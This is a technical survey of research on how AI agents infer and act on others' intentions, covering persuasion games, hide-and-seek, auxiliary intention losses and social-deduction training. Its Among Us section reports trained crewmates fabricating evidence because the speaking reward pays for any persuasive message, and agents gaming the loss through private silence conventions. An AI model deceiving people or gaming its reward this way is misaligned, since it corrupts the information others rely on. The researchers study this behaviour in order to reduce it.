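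o1-preview dates from 2024, but its successor, o3, repeated the pattern. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that o3 succeeded in 65% of games when it could see the target's mental states and in 6% when it could not. This time the model did ask questions, 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people, but it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people.

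What o3 lacked is less clear. The researchers suggest that it may associate mental states with behaviour without understanding how one causes the other. They also acknowledge that it may struggle to plan several steps ahead or keep track of who knows what, or may depend on conversational cues that the program never gives. A second experiment makes the last possibility more plausible. When people played the target with assigned preferences, o3 succeeded in 51% of games with hidden minds, while human persuaders succeeded in 34%. People may volunteer what they know, or give in to good rhetoric. The percentages are rough, since the researchers had to exclude more than half of the games, mostly because the targets had not followed their assigned preferences from the start.

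### Changing what others believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models the opposite task. Nothing is hidden from the agent, which must make characters believe particular things by controlling what they see. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The agent can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about other characters' beliefs.

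For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same goals had been achieved, and asked the models what each character believed and where things were. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The figures below cover the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| | Answered all the questions | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
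| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Three of the models could usually work out what the characters would believe but often failed to bring those beliefs about. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It completed 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, so its answers were a poor guide to whether it could act. Slater and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggested that models increasingly trained as agents may do better when a task requires them to act.

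The gap in the other three models partly reflects the difficulty of planning, not only a failure to use known beliefs. To answer the questions, a model only has to follow a finished story, but to act it has to find a sequence of moves that achieves every goal at once. The characters also went wherever the agent sent them and never acted on their own. GPT-5's score shows that it could plan around beliefs when it knew exactly how they would form, but it would not have that certainty about an opponent in Diplomacy or hide-and-seek. Comparing the models with people also requires some care, because the people used a drag-and-drop display after an earlier group had done unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models received.

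### Do the findings conflict?

Riemer and colleagues found that models couldn't use what they knew, while Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used a belief well when given it but struggled to infer it. The two teams tested different models on different tasks, which explains most of the conflict.

The clearest evidence comes from hide-and-seek, where Xie and colleagues also checked whether models acted on their own predictions. Before any training on the game, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose the right reply to its own prediction in 96% of decisions as hider but only 39% as seeker. It seems to have leaned towards the opposite of the predicted choice in both roles, which is right for a hider and wrong for a seeker. GPT-5.4 chose the right reply to its own prediction every time in a small test of the same game, with 54 decisions for each of three prompts. This gap between predicting and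 acting therefore appeared in the small model but not in the larger one, though the two were not compared under matched conditions.

The other studies fit this pattern. The distilled DeepSeek model exploited a fixed opponent that older models could not, and when shown another agent's mental state, o1-preview used it far better than GPT-4o did. These results suggest models that reason before answering can usually get from a known state to a good action when the step is short. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the models also differed in size, training and age.

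Some of the second gap may have returned when GPT-5.4 played live with its reasoning turned off. Xie and colleagues asked it to write down the opponent's strategy, its next choice and the best reply before acting. As hider against ToM2, it scored 9.0 points more per match than when it gave only its action, equivalent to winning four or five extra rounds. As seeker, it gained 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Writing out the steps does not always help, since Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower with the same format as seeker against the opponent that repeats wins and switches after losses.

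For recent models, inferring intentions looks like the more serious problem in games with a hidden opponent, but acting on them remains a problem when an agent has to plan several moves ahead. A firmer comparison would test one current model against the same opponent throughout, first hiding the belief, then supplying it, and then requiring several moves to exploit it.

### When several minds fit one history

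The evidence may account for part of the first gap, because the same history can fit several explanations. Suppose an opponent playing seeker has looked on the left three times and found the agent there each time. It may prefer the left, be repeating a choice that wins, or have learned that the agent tends to hide there. If the agent now hides on the right, an opponent that repeats wins will switch after its loss, one with a fixed preference will usually stay, and one that learns will shift its estimate gradually. An agent can run this test in live play but not when reading a recorded match.

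Xie and colleagues showed that a correct belief may not be enough to follow an opponent over time. They constructed pairs of internal states that gave the same probability but changed differently after the next round. An agent that remembers only "the opponent thinks I will go left with probability 0.6" therefore lacks information it needs for its next estimate. But when the researchers had the true rules and starting state, they could reconstruct the beliefs almost exactly by replaying the match.

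Ambiguity therefore limits an agent that doesn't know the rules. The trained predictor's much better forecasts suggest that ambiguity was not the main limit for GPT-5.4, at least for an agent that knows what kinds of opponent to expect. Nobody has measured how much ambiguity remains for a newcomer.

### Memory

Lack of memory may also explain the failure, and *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 20 sessions of 100 poker hands each. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes in a file between hands. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with files and half of those without. Another copy of the model graded the agents' notes from 0 (nothing about any opponent) to 5 (reasoning about what an opponent thought of the agent). The notes reached at least level 2 in every session with files,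 and usually level 3 or higher. Every session without files scored 0. The strategy advice made no clear difference to the scores.

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind. Their design can't show that it is necessary. The grades were based on the agents' memory files, and the researchers had forbidden some agents to write any. Those agents would have scored 0 however well they understood their opponents.

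The evidence from play is weaker but more informative. Agents with access to files followed a cautious standard strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for agents without, which suggests that keeping notes changed how they played. Lin and Hou interpret the departures from this strategy as attempts to exploit particular opponents. But they checked 56 descriptions of opponents, and only 55.4% were right about the direction of the opponent's difference from the table average, which is not significantly better than chance. The players may have differed little, since they were all copies of one model. Every player in a session also had the same access to files, so the study does not show whether an agent with notes would beat one without.

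Xie and colleagues tested a different kind of memory in hide-and-seek. GPT-5.4 always saw the full history, and in some conditions it also saw its own earlier forecasts and belief reports. This brought no consistent gain, although a test of only six matches could have missed a modest one. The two studies are compatible, because a file can preserve observations that an agent would otherwise lose over a long session, while an agent that can already see every round gains only its own earlier opinions, including the mistaken ones. The evidence shows that agents with a place to write will write about their opponents, but it is still conjecture that memory is what allows them to understand those opponents.

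### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models did not do steadily better at hide-and-seek, which suggests that the trouble is not a general lack of ability. Against ToM2, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. Larger models might play more regularly and so be easier to predict, but nobody has tested this.

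More reasoning effort did not consistently help either. As hider against ToM2, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B won 48.4% of rounds at low effort, 47.0% at medium and 47.7% at high. Google's Gemma 4 improved from 31% of rounds to 48% when it reasoned, though the two runs were not matched. The reasoning version of Gemma averaged 43.9 points out of 50 against the opponent that repeats wins and switches after losses, so it could discover and exploit a simple habit.

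Xie and colleagues found no steady gain for these open models in this one game. That result can't be extended to the strongest models of late 2026, which they did not test and which have improved quickly at hidden-role games. Gemma's 48% win rate against ToM2 is also hard to interpret. It might mean that Gemma partly understood an opponent that was modelling it in return, but an agent that had stopped predicting and chose at random would win about as often.

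## How can intention prediction be built into training?

In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 usually chose well when researchers told it what its opponent believed, but it had trouble inferring that belief from the history. Training can target that inference directly. Researchers developed most of the methods for this on small neural networks that play grid games, and some now use similar methods with language models.

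### The extra loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. When intention prediction is an auxiliary objective, the total loss has two parts:

L = L_action + w × L_intention, where L_intention = −log P(true intention)

P(true intention) is the probability the model gave to the correct intention, and w sets how much the prediction counts. The intention loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero.

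Suppose a Diplomacy model is learning from recorded games. It gives a probability of 0.5 to the move that France should make and 0.25 to England's true intention, a landing at Brest. With a weight of 0.5, the total is:

−log 0.5 + 0.5 × (−log 0.25) = 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386

Raising the probability of the true intention to 0.5 would reduce the total by 0.347, as much as raising the probability of the correct move from 0.5 to about 0.71.

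Training uses the gradient to change each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. In a shared network, the early layers turn the history into an internal representation, and two small output layers, called heads, use it to predict an action and an intention. Each loss changes its own head, and both change the shared layers. With the usual kind of head, the push on the correct option's score is one minus its probability. In the example, the push is 0.5 for the move and 0.75 for the intention, which the intention loss's weight reduces to 0.375. If the model already gave the correct move a probability of 1, the action loss would no longer change the parameters, but the intention loss would still make the shared layers record whatever distinguishes a landing from a sincere offer of support. The action head can then use that information, though the intention loss doesn't force it to.

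Reinforcement learning has no correct move to copy, so a loss based on reward replaces the action loss. In *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019) added a second loss for predicting the other agent's next action and tested different weights for it. All the weights worked about equally well when the teammate wandered about. When the teammate stuck to a fixed path, the best results came from a weight of 0.1 and from one that started at 1 and shrank quickly. The researchers suspect that this teammate was easy to learn, so a larger weight only distracted the agent from learning to play.

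A language model predicts an intention as text. The text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is the sum of the losses on each token. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), the researchers build training examples by cutting off a recorded episode, adding a request to list the next few actions, and using the actions that followed as the correct answer. Their model forecasts its own actions, but the same format would work for a partner's actions.

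### Where to put the prediction

Trainers can add a loss for predicting intentions to the model that acts. This adds no computation during play, because they can remove the intention head once training ends. But the model may learn to predict intentions well without using the predictions to choose its actions.

A separate predictor can instead pass its output to the actor. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out what a person is trying to build. A language model lists likely actions for each candidate goal and compares them with what the person has done. The robot's planner then receives the resulting probabilities. The researchers describe this as inverse planning. People can inspect such a predictor or replace it without retraining the actor. But its mistakes also reach the actor directly, and the housekeeping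 agents described earlier completed fewer tasks when they had to predict their partner first.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, compared an extra loss with a design that forces the model to use its predictions. Their models watch simulated pedestrians and predict which of 24 places each one is heading for. The pedestrians have stable preferences, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. The table shows how often each model named the right destination when the pedestrians held combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training:

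| | Familiar pedestrians, half the path | Familiar pedestrians, whole path | New pedestrians, half the path | New pedestrians, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on destinations only | 26.3% | 41.3% | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| Extra losses for preferences and beliefs | 28.5% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Same losses, with past behaviour available only through the predicted preferences and beliefs | 34.4% | 51.9% | 38.0% | 55.9% |

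The extra losses alone added between half a point and three points, and making the model rely on its predictions added another six to eleven. Beliefs may have contributed little, since removing the belief predictor changed accuracy by less than one point in tests with familiar belief patterns. These models only watch, so the experiment doesn't show whether an acting agent would benefit in the same way.

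Trainers can also reward correct forecasts by adding a bonus to the agent's reward for winning. This is convenient for models that write their forecasts as text, but the signal is weaker. A model that guesses evenly among 44 possible intentions will get the bonus about once in 44 attempts, whereas the intention loss raises the probability of the right answer every time. If the bonus depends only on naming the right action, the model should always name the most likely one and has no incentive to report its confidence. A bonus based on the Brier score is highest on average when the model reports the probability it actually assigns.

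Another risk of rewarding forecasts is that an agent can earn the reward by making other players easier to predict. For example, a French player who keeps an army in Brest all game can correctly forecast every turn that nobody will land there. A loss computed only on forecasts of recorded play does not reward steering the game this way.

Finally, a language model can write a guess about what the other person believes or wants before it acts. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) fine-tunes a model both to write such guesses and to produce its next utterance from an input that includes a mental state. The written guesses are easy to read, but they may not guide the action. For example, the distilled DeepSeek model played rock, paper, scissors well while stating poor predictions.

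Training a model to copy good reports may not be enough to improve its conclusions either. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) has models write if–then rules that link what a character in a story sees to what they believe and do. Supervised training on these rules did not reliably improve the models' answers. Reinforcement learning with the rules raised average accuracy by 7.2% compared with reinforcement learning on free-form reasoning, and the models wrote less.

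### Where the right answers come from

All these designs need a label that stands for the true intention. The cleanest labels come from the game's own hidden information. In a hidden-role game such as Among Us, the software records who the impostors are, and in hide-and-seek Xie and colleagues could read their programs' beliefs and exact choice probabilities. Training on these labels assumes that they record what the agent needs to predict. They may not, since a model can correctly identify an impostor without being able to predict whom the impostor will attack next. Outside simulations, such labels don't exist. Doering and colleagues point out that without them, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned a pattern of behaviour that accompanies those states.

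Where the game holds no such record, researchers can label the other agent's intention by what it does next. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) use the next high-level action as the label for every step that leads up to it. If a cook crosses the kitchen and picks up an onion, every step of the walk is labelled as intending to pick up that onion. Ni and colleagues explicitly assume that agents don't change their minds on the way and that they control the game well enough to do what they intend. If the cook sets out for an onion but notices that a soup is ready and fetches a plate instead, the label for the whole walk is wrong. The agent in training can also cause such errors. If it plays France and moves an army into Brest, an English fleet heading there might turn away, and the fleet would then be labelled as if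 it had never meant to land.

Players can also declare their plans, as people did when Wongkamjan and colleagues asked them to enter their moves before negotiating. Declarations can capture intentions that never lead to an action. They are reliable only if players have a plan, report it honestly and don't change it because somebody asked. Language agents can declare a plan at every turn, but the plan may have little to do with their later actions.

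The easiest labels to get are another model's guesses, which researchers can add to any existing record. Cicero's message labels were made this way. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) uses language models to label a two-person search team's conversation with each member's beliefs, goals and commitments. A model trained on such labels will copy the annotator's mistakes as well as its correct guesses.

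A system can take those mistakes for knowledge if they recur. In Cao, Xu and colleagues' *SOM* (2026), a language model explains each of its opponent's moves after the fact. The system collects the explanations in a graph of the opponent's reasoning and keeps the most frequent factors. This is sensible if the errors vary between explanations. But if the model habitually mistakes bluffs for confidence, that error will recur and stay in the graph. *SOM* uses the graph to guide prompts and does not train on it, but training labels made this way would have the same weakness.

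### From ToMnet to Generalized Intention Modeling

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trains a network called ToMnet to predict what agents will do by observing many of them in simple grid worlds. One part of the network summarises an agent's character from its past episodes, another estimates its current mental state from the present episode, and a third uses both to predict its actions. Because ToMnet trains on many agents, it starts with reasonable predictions about a new agent and refines them after a few observations. When the agents could see only part of their world, ToMnet learned to predict actions based on false beliefs, and with training on the agents' beliefs it could also report them. However, ToMnet never has to act on its predictions. *ToMCAT* (2025) later extended the design to infer the intentions of teammates.

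*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduces Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent infers another player's goal by finding the goal that would have led it to act the same way. The agent uses a single network that chooses an action from the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the network from the other player's side and adjusts the guess until the network gives a high probability to the move the other player just made. This is inverse planning with the agent's own policy used in place of the other player's. The method needs no labels apart from observed moves, but it assumes that the other player is much like the agent.

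Raileanu and colleagues tested Self Other-Modeling in a game where two partners collect coins of three colours. Each partner has a secret colour. Coins of either secret colour earn both players points, and coins of the third colour lose them points. For comparison, they trained one agent with an extra head that predicted its partner's next move, and another that received the output of a separate predictor. With five possible moves, both predictions were correct about half the time. Yet both agents collected as many harmful coins as coins of their partner's colour, while agents with Self Other-Modeling collected significantly more of the partner's colour. An agent can evidently learn to predict its partner's next move without learning to act on the partner's goal.

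Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the other designs in a game where two players compete for the same scarce ingredients. Its lead was smaller in a game about opening doors for a partner, where it took longer to infer the goal.

An agent often can't see what others see or do, so Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used that information only during training. In their method, LIAM, an encoder summarises the agent's own observations and actions, and a decoder learns to reconstruct from the summary what the other agent saw and did. After training, they discard the decoder, and the agent uses the summary to choose its actions. The reward never changes the encoder, so the predictor is separate from the actor, though both learn at the same time.

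In one game used to test LIAM, each of two agents must go to the landmark of its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. The agent sends messages and watches how the partner reacts. After ten steps, LIAM's summary revealed the agent's own colour with more than 90% accuracy. In all three games tested, LIAM scored closer to an agent that could see everything the others saw and did than to one with no model of them. However, the tests used the same ten sets of behaviour as the training.

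Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any one target suits every game. Their system, MIX, has separate predictors for the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game, and the agent's own future reward. The reward predictor learns to distinguish the total reward the agent went on to earn from totals taken from other moments. Its loss is again minus the log probability of the right answer. Another component learns from the reward how much weight to give each predictor's summary.

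Future reward reflects what the opponent is about to do to the agent, but it also depends on luck and on how well the agent plays, so it is not an intention in the usual sense. A simple classifier could identify the opponent from the reward predictor's summary with accuracy well above chance. The reward predictor had the most influence in two of the four games. In a simplified form of poker, where the opponent's card is hidden, the predictors of the opponent's observations and of future states had more influence.

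MIX broadly matched or beat the other methods, including LIAM, and mostly kept its lead against unfamiliar opponents, although scores generally fell. In a test on one of the games, a single encoder trained on all four losses did worse than four separate encoders with the same total number of parameters. Adding many prediction losses to a shared network may therefore hurt performance.

### Recognising a partner in Overcooked

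Ni and colleagues used intention prediction to choose between ready-made strategies in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver the soup. They wanted an agent that would recognise what kind of partner it had and adapt, because an agent that trains with many different partners tends to settle on one style that works tolerably with all of them.

They first trained ten pairs of cooks, with random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs developed different habits. They then grouped the pairs by how well members of different pairs worked together. The similarity of two pairs is the sum of their scores after swapping members, divided by the sum of their scores with their usual partners. For each group, they trained a specialist to cooperate with its members.

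The predictors describe a partner's intention with 44 concepts. These come from 11 kinds of high-level action, such as taking an onion from a pile or delivering a dish, in up to four locations each. The label c is 1 for the partner's next such action and 0 for the others, and ĉ is the predicted probability. The loss adds up the errors over all the concepts (the paper's version omits the minus sign):

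L = −Σ [c log ĉ + (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ)]

If the partner is about to take an onion, and the predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to taking an onion, 0.2 to taking a plate and zero to everything else, the loss is −log 0.6 − log 0.8, or about 0.73.

Each group has its own predictor, and a global predictor learns from all the groups. During play, the system measures how far each group's predictions are from the global ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree. It adds up these divergences from the start of the episode and hands control to the specialist with the smallest total. If the global predictor gives an onion pickup a probability of 0.8, a group predictor that gives it 0.7 adds 0.03 to its total, while one that gives it 0.2 adds 0.83. The system doesn't check the predictions directly against the partner's next action, so a mistake by the global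 predictor can make it choose the wrong specialist.

Ni and colleagues tested the system with ten unfamiliar partners in seven kitchens and compared it with a single agent trained with all the training partners. The system matched or beat that agent in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, increasing the number of training partners from 5 to 75 helped both, but helped the system with specialists more. The unfamiliar partners were agents, not people, and were trained with the same algorithm and the same kind of random bonuses as the training partners.

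The intention labels may have contributed little. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 concepts with the game's six basic controls, such as moving left, average performance fell only slightly. Performance also fell when they either removed the grouping or stopped using predictions to choose a specialist. The main benefit therefore seems to come from recognising a partner's style, and the partner's basic movements may be nearly enough for that.

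### Would winning teach it anyway?

An extra prediction loss gives an agent more to learn from. In the coin game, each agent gets one reward after 20 steps but sees ten of its partner's moves, each of which can correct a prediction. The agent also can't tell from the reward what it misunderstood about the game. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent trained on reward alone may overlook information about its teammates that doesn't directly affect its own reward. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extra predictions help most when they matter for the task and the agent can't read the answer from its current observation. Intentions in Diplomacy fit this description, since the board shows where a fleet is but not where its player plans to move it.

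Some evidence suggests that what an agent predicts matters, and not only the extra practice. When Papoudakis and colleagues had LIAM predict the agent's own next observation and action instead of the other agent's, it scored lowest of all the versions they tried. In a small version of the bomb-laying game Pommerman, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues found that agents scored higher when they also predicted their opponent's moves. These agents learned to block the opponent's path so that the opponent was caught in an explosion, which the agent trained without predictions never did.

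But agents may also learn about intentions because this helps them win. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, without training them to predict one another. A linear decoder applied to an agent's first hidden layer correctly predicted another agent's final landmark 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The same decoder generally did worse with the agent's raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to decode. An intention loss might therefore be partly redundant for such agents. However, the decoding results don't show that the agents used the information, and accuracy of 50–70% left plenty of room for improvement.

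The standard version of this training also produced agents that badly overfitted to their partners. In one run, an agent took the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes. Matiisen and colleagues then replaced its partners with two agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The team succeeded 78% of the time when the agent's usual landmark was left free, but only 2% or 5% of the time when a different one was left free. The decoding result came from another version, in which the researchers shuffled the agents' order in every episode so that no agent could rely on fixed habits. Those agents did about as well with the unfamiliar partners as with each other.

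An intention loss alone would not have fixed the overfitting. If a partner goes to the same landmark 99% of the time, a model can ignore the partner's movements, always give that landmark a probability of 0.99, and have an average loss of only about 0.06. Shuffling the agents removes this shortcut, so a model has to use the partner's movements to keep the loss low.

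## Does training an agent to predict others improve its play?

The strongest evidence that training an agent to predict others can improve its play comes from a hidden-role game. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models to play a version of Among Us, with and without a loss for learning to identify the player secretly working against the rest. Studies of conversation and of Diplomacy provide less direct evidence.

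### Finding the impostor

In the standard version of the game, four crewmates and one impostor move around a two-by-two grid of rooms. Each crewmate has four tasks and sees nothing while working on one. The impostor can kill a crewmate in the same room, but then has to wait before killing again. When a player reports a body, everyone meets, sends two messages of at most 20 tokens each, and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the impostor or finishing every task, and the impostor wins once only one crewmate is left. Players see who shares their room and who is leaving it, so they have evidence to discuss.

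The researchers used RWKV, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. It keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text it has read, which makes training practical when one player's record of a game runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Before training, the model named the impostor correctly 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

Before the discussion and between messages, the software asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives each player. The answers have no effect on the game. The listening loss applies the intention loss described earlier to these answers. It is minus the log of the probability a crewmate gives the true impostor. If a message raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.45, the crewmate's loss falls from 1.39 to 0.80.

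The speaking reward uses the same answers. Sarkar and colleagues add up the living crewmates' probabilities for the true impostor before and after each message, and the speaker's reward is the change in the total. Suppose the three living crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, a total of 1.00. One of them then reports seeing Green leave the room where the body was. If Green is the impostor and the probabilities rise to 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40, the total is 1.45 and the speaker earns 0.45. If Green is innocent and the total falls to 0.80, the speaker loses 0.20. Training needs no examples of human play, because the game software records who the impostor is.

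### What each signal added

Sarkar and colleagues trained each version three times and tested it in the standard game. The listening-only model always played the impostor and one of the crewmates, so the versions differed only in the remaining crewmates.

The untrained model won less than 20% of games, and so did an untrained version with 7 billion parameters. Outcome-only training did much better. Adding the listening loss and the speaking reward doubled the win rate of outcome-only training, with most of the gain coming from the listening loss. Even without a reward for speaking, crewmates who had learned to identify the impostor often shared their suspicions in the discussion.

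Despite its name, the outcome-only version also earned small rewards for completing tasks, and every trained version also learned to predict its own next observation. General practice at prediction therefore can't explain the difference between the versions, and the crewmates benefited specifically from predicting the hidden fact that mattered most.

Outcome-only training could destroy this ability. When the researchers started it from the listening-only model, which could already identify impostors, the model soon went back to voting for every player with equal probability. This happened because the reward gives little information about whether any single vote was right. A crewmate who votes for the impostor still loses if the others outvote it, and one who votes for another crewmate still wins if the others get it right. The landmark agents described earlier did learn something about each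 other's plans from reward alone, but in that task an agent that misjudged its partners' destinations would often go to the wrong landmark itself.

The listening-only model was trained on games in which the players moved at random and the untrained model wrote all the messages. This raised its accuracy at naming the impostor from 20% to 62%. A version with 169 million parameters reached 60% with the same training, while the untrained 7-billion-parameter version scored 22%, so the training target mattered far more than size. The messages in those games were mostly unfocused, which suggests that the models learned largely from what they had seen, such as a player walking away from a body. "Listening" is therefore a slightly misleading name. The experiment does not separate learning to interpret messages from learning to interpret movements.

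A larger limitation is that in Among Us the prediction is almost the same as the decision. Crewmates answer a survey about whom they would vote for, so a model that answers it better will also vote better. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a player who correctly predicts a landing at Brest still has to find the right orders in reply. The Among Us results are good evidence that training with a prediction loss can teach a model to infer something hidden, but they don't test whether the model can use that inference to choose a different kind of action.

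### Other maps and cleverer impostors

The versions generally kept the same ranking when the shape of the map, the number of tasks or the number of players changed. Training had included three maps and three to five tasks per crewmate, but always four crewmates, so only the changes in player numbers were new to the models. All versions won less often with more tasks and more often with more crewmates, since a larger crew can eject an innocent player and still try again.

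Crewmates might beat a fixed impostor with a simple trick, so Sarkar and colleagues also trained impostors against the crewmates, then crewmates against those impostors, and so on. The impostors earned a reward for lowering the crewmates' belief that the true culprit was guilty. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run. The impostors had learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse their accusers. This sometimes worked, because crewmates who had not witnessed the murder tended to support whatever others claimed. The good team in Blood on the Clocktower, which used a far stronger model, made a more sophisticated version of the same mistake when it trusted the false Investigator.

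No people played in these tests, so a win rate just above one half does not show how the crewmates would do against a human impostor.

### Silence and invented evidence

In early experiments, crewmates found ways to identify the impostor without inferring anything about it. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent in discussions and vote for whoever spoke. The impostor had not learned this convention, so it spoke and was voted out. In other runs, the crewmates all waited in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or vote out the first player to leave. Both tricks produced almost perfect win rates but would fail against an impostor that knew about them.

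The prediction loss could not prevent these shortcuts, because a crewmate who votes for the only speaker has a very low listening loss. Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by always including one crewmate that did not learn. It kept talking and moving, so the others could no longer rely on a private signal.

If training did not keep the model close enough to its original way of writing, discussions turned into random tokens. Models also began using the symbols for game actions in their speech, but the loss for predicting observations largely fixed this.

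Crewmates in the final version often accused the real impostor but sometimes made up the evidence. In one published discussion, Yellow has found Purple's body. Green then claims that Red killed Blue in a different room. Blue, who is alive, agrees in the next message that Red is the impostor. Red is the impostor, and the vote goes against Red.

The speaking reward makes this kind of behaviour likely because it favours any message that moves the others towards the right suspect, true or false. A crewmate who is fairly sure of the culprit but has seen nothing specific can get a higher reward by inventing a sighting than by admitting to a hunch. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether larger models would do the same, since a small model may misremember what it saw. They consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game. In this game, training could reward truthful messages, because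 the software could check each claim against the record of play.

### The same idea in other games

A newer paper, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), finds a similar difference between reading other players and influencing them. Its models are somewhat larger, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, and it mainly uses Avalon and One Night Werewolf, two more hidden-role games. Rewards for reading other players made the models better at inferring roles from discussion, updating their beliefs as evidence came in, and predicting other players' decisions. Rewards for influence taught models to steer votes, but these gains depended more on the exact reward and the setting. Both kinds of gain are in components of play, not in games won.

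An extra prediction loss can also make agents play worse. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents that were not language models learned to survive in a simulated world, some with an added loss for predicting the other players. The agents with the added loss did worse in almost all cases. One possible reason is that the prediction targets included other players' positions and inventories, which may have been of little use to an agent pursuing its own tasks. In Among Us, by contrast, agents predicted who the impostor was, which was central to the game. Another possible reason is that all the agents were beginners, so there was no skilled player whose behaviour was worth predicting. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of prediction about others will help.

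### Mental states chosen for their usefulness

Conversation offers no such obvious target, because nobody records what the speakers intend. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* instead trains its agent, ToMAgent, on guesses that led to good outcomes, whether or not they were true. The training uses Sotopia, a collection of role-play scenarios in which two characters with private goals talk. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep.

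To create ToMAgent's training data, the model is given the opening turns of a conversation and writes two descriptions of what the characters believe, want, intend, feel or know. For each description, it writes two possible next lines. A simulation continues each of the four versions for up to four turns, and another language model scores how far both characters have achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. The training examples are the mental states and next lines from every version with an average score of at least 9, or from the best version if none reaches 9.

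The table shows the average goal score in new conversations. The first figure in each pair covers all 90 scenarios and the second covers the 14 hardest:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.25 / 4.96 | 7.26 / 5.26 | 6.11 / 4.22 |
| Untrained, writes mental states before speaking | 5.93 / 5.27 | 7.30 / 5.86 | 6.67 / 4.80 |
| Trained on next lines only | 6.60 / 5.23 | 7.43 / 5.70 | 6.88 / 4.85 |
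| Trained on mental states only | 6.69 / 5.42 | 7.46 / 6.30 | 6.46 / 5.06 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 6.84 / 5.88 | 7.67 / 6.32 | 7.48 / 5.68 |

ToMAgent scored highest throughout. It beat the version trained only on next lines by 0.24 to 0.60 points over all scenarios and by 0.62 to 0.83 on the hardest ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on mental states, because ToMAgent also wrote them out before speaking, which gave it a chance to reason first.

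Comparing the second and fourth rows better isolates the effect of training, because both versions write mental states before they speak but only one has trained on them. Training raised the score in five of the six cases, by 0.15 to 0.76 points, and lowered it by 0.21 in the other. Two of the gains are about the size of the normal variation between runs. Training on mental states therefore seems to help, but by less than in the headline comparison.

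In these tests both characters were copies of the same trained model. The results were more mixed when the researchers paired ToMAgent with untrained partners of four sizes on the hardest scenarios. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 4.29 on its own goal, compared with 4.02 for the untrained model that wrote mental states. The 3-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower than its untrained counterpart, 3.77 compared with 3.85, but the average for the two characters rose, so its partners must have gained. One would expect this, because the training favored outputs that were good for both sides. In successful conversations, ToMAgent relied more on compromise, accommodation and offering solutions.

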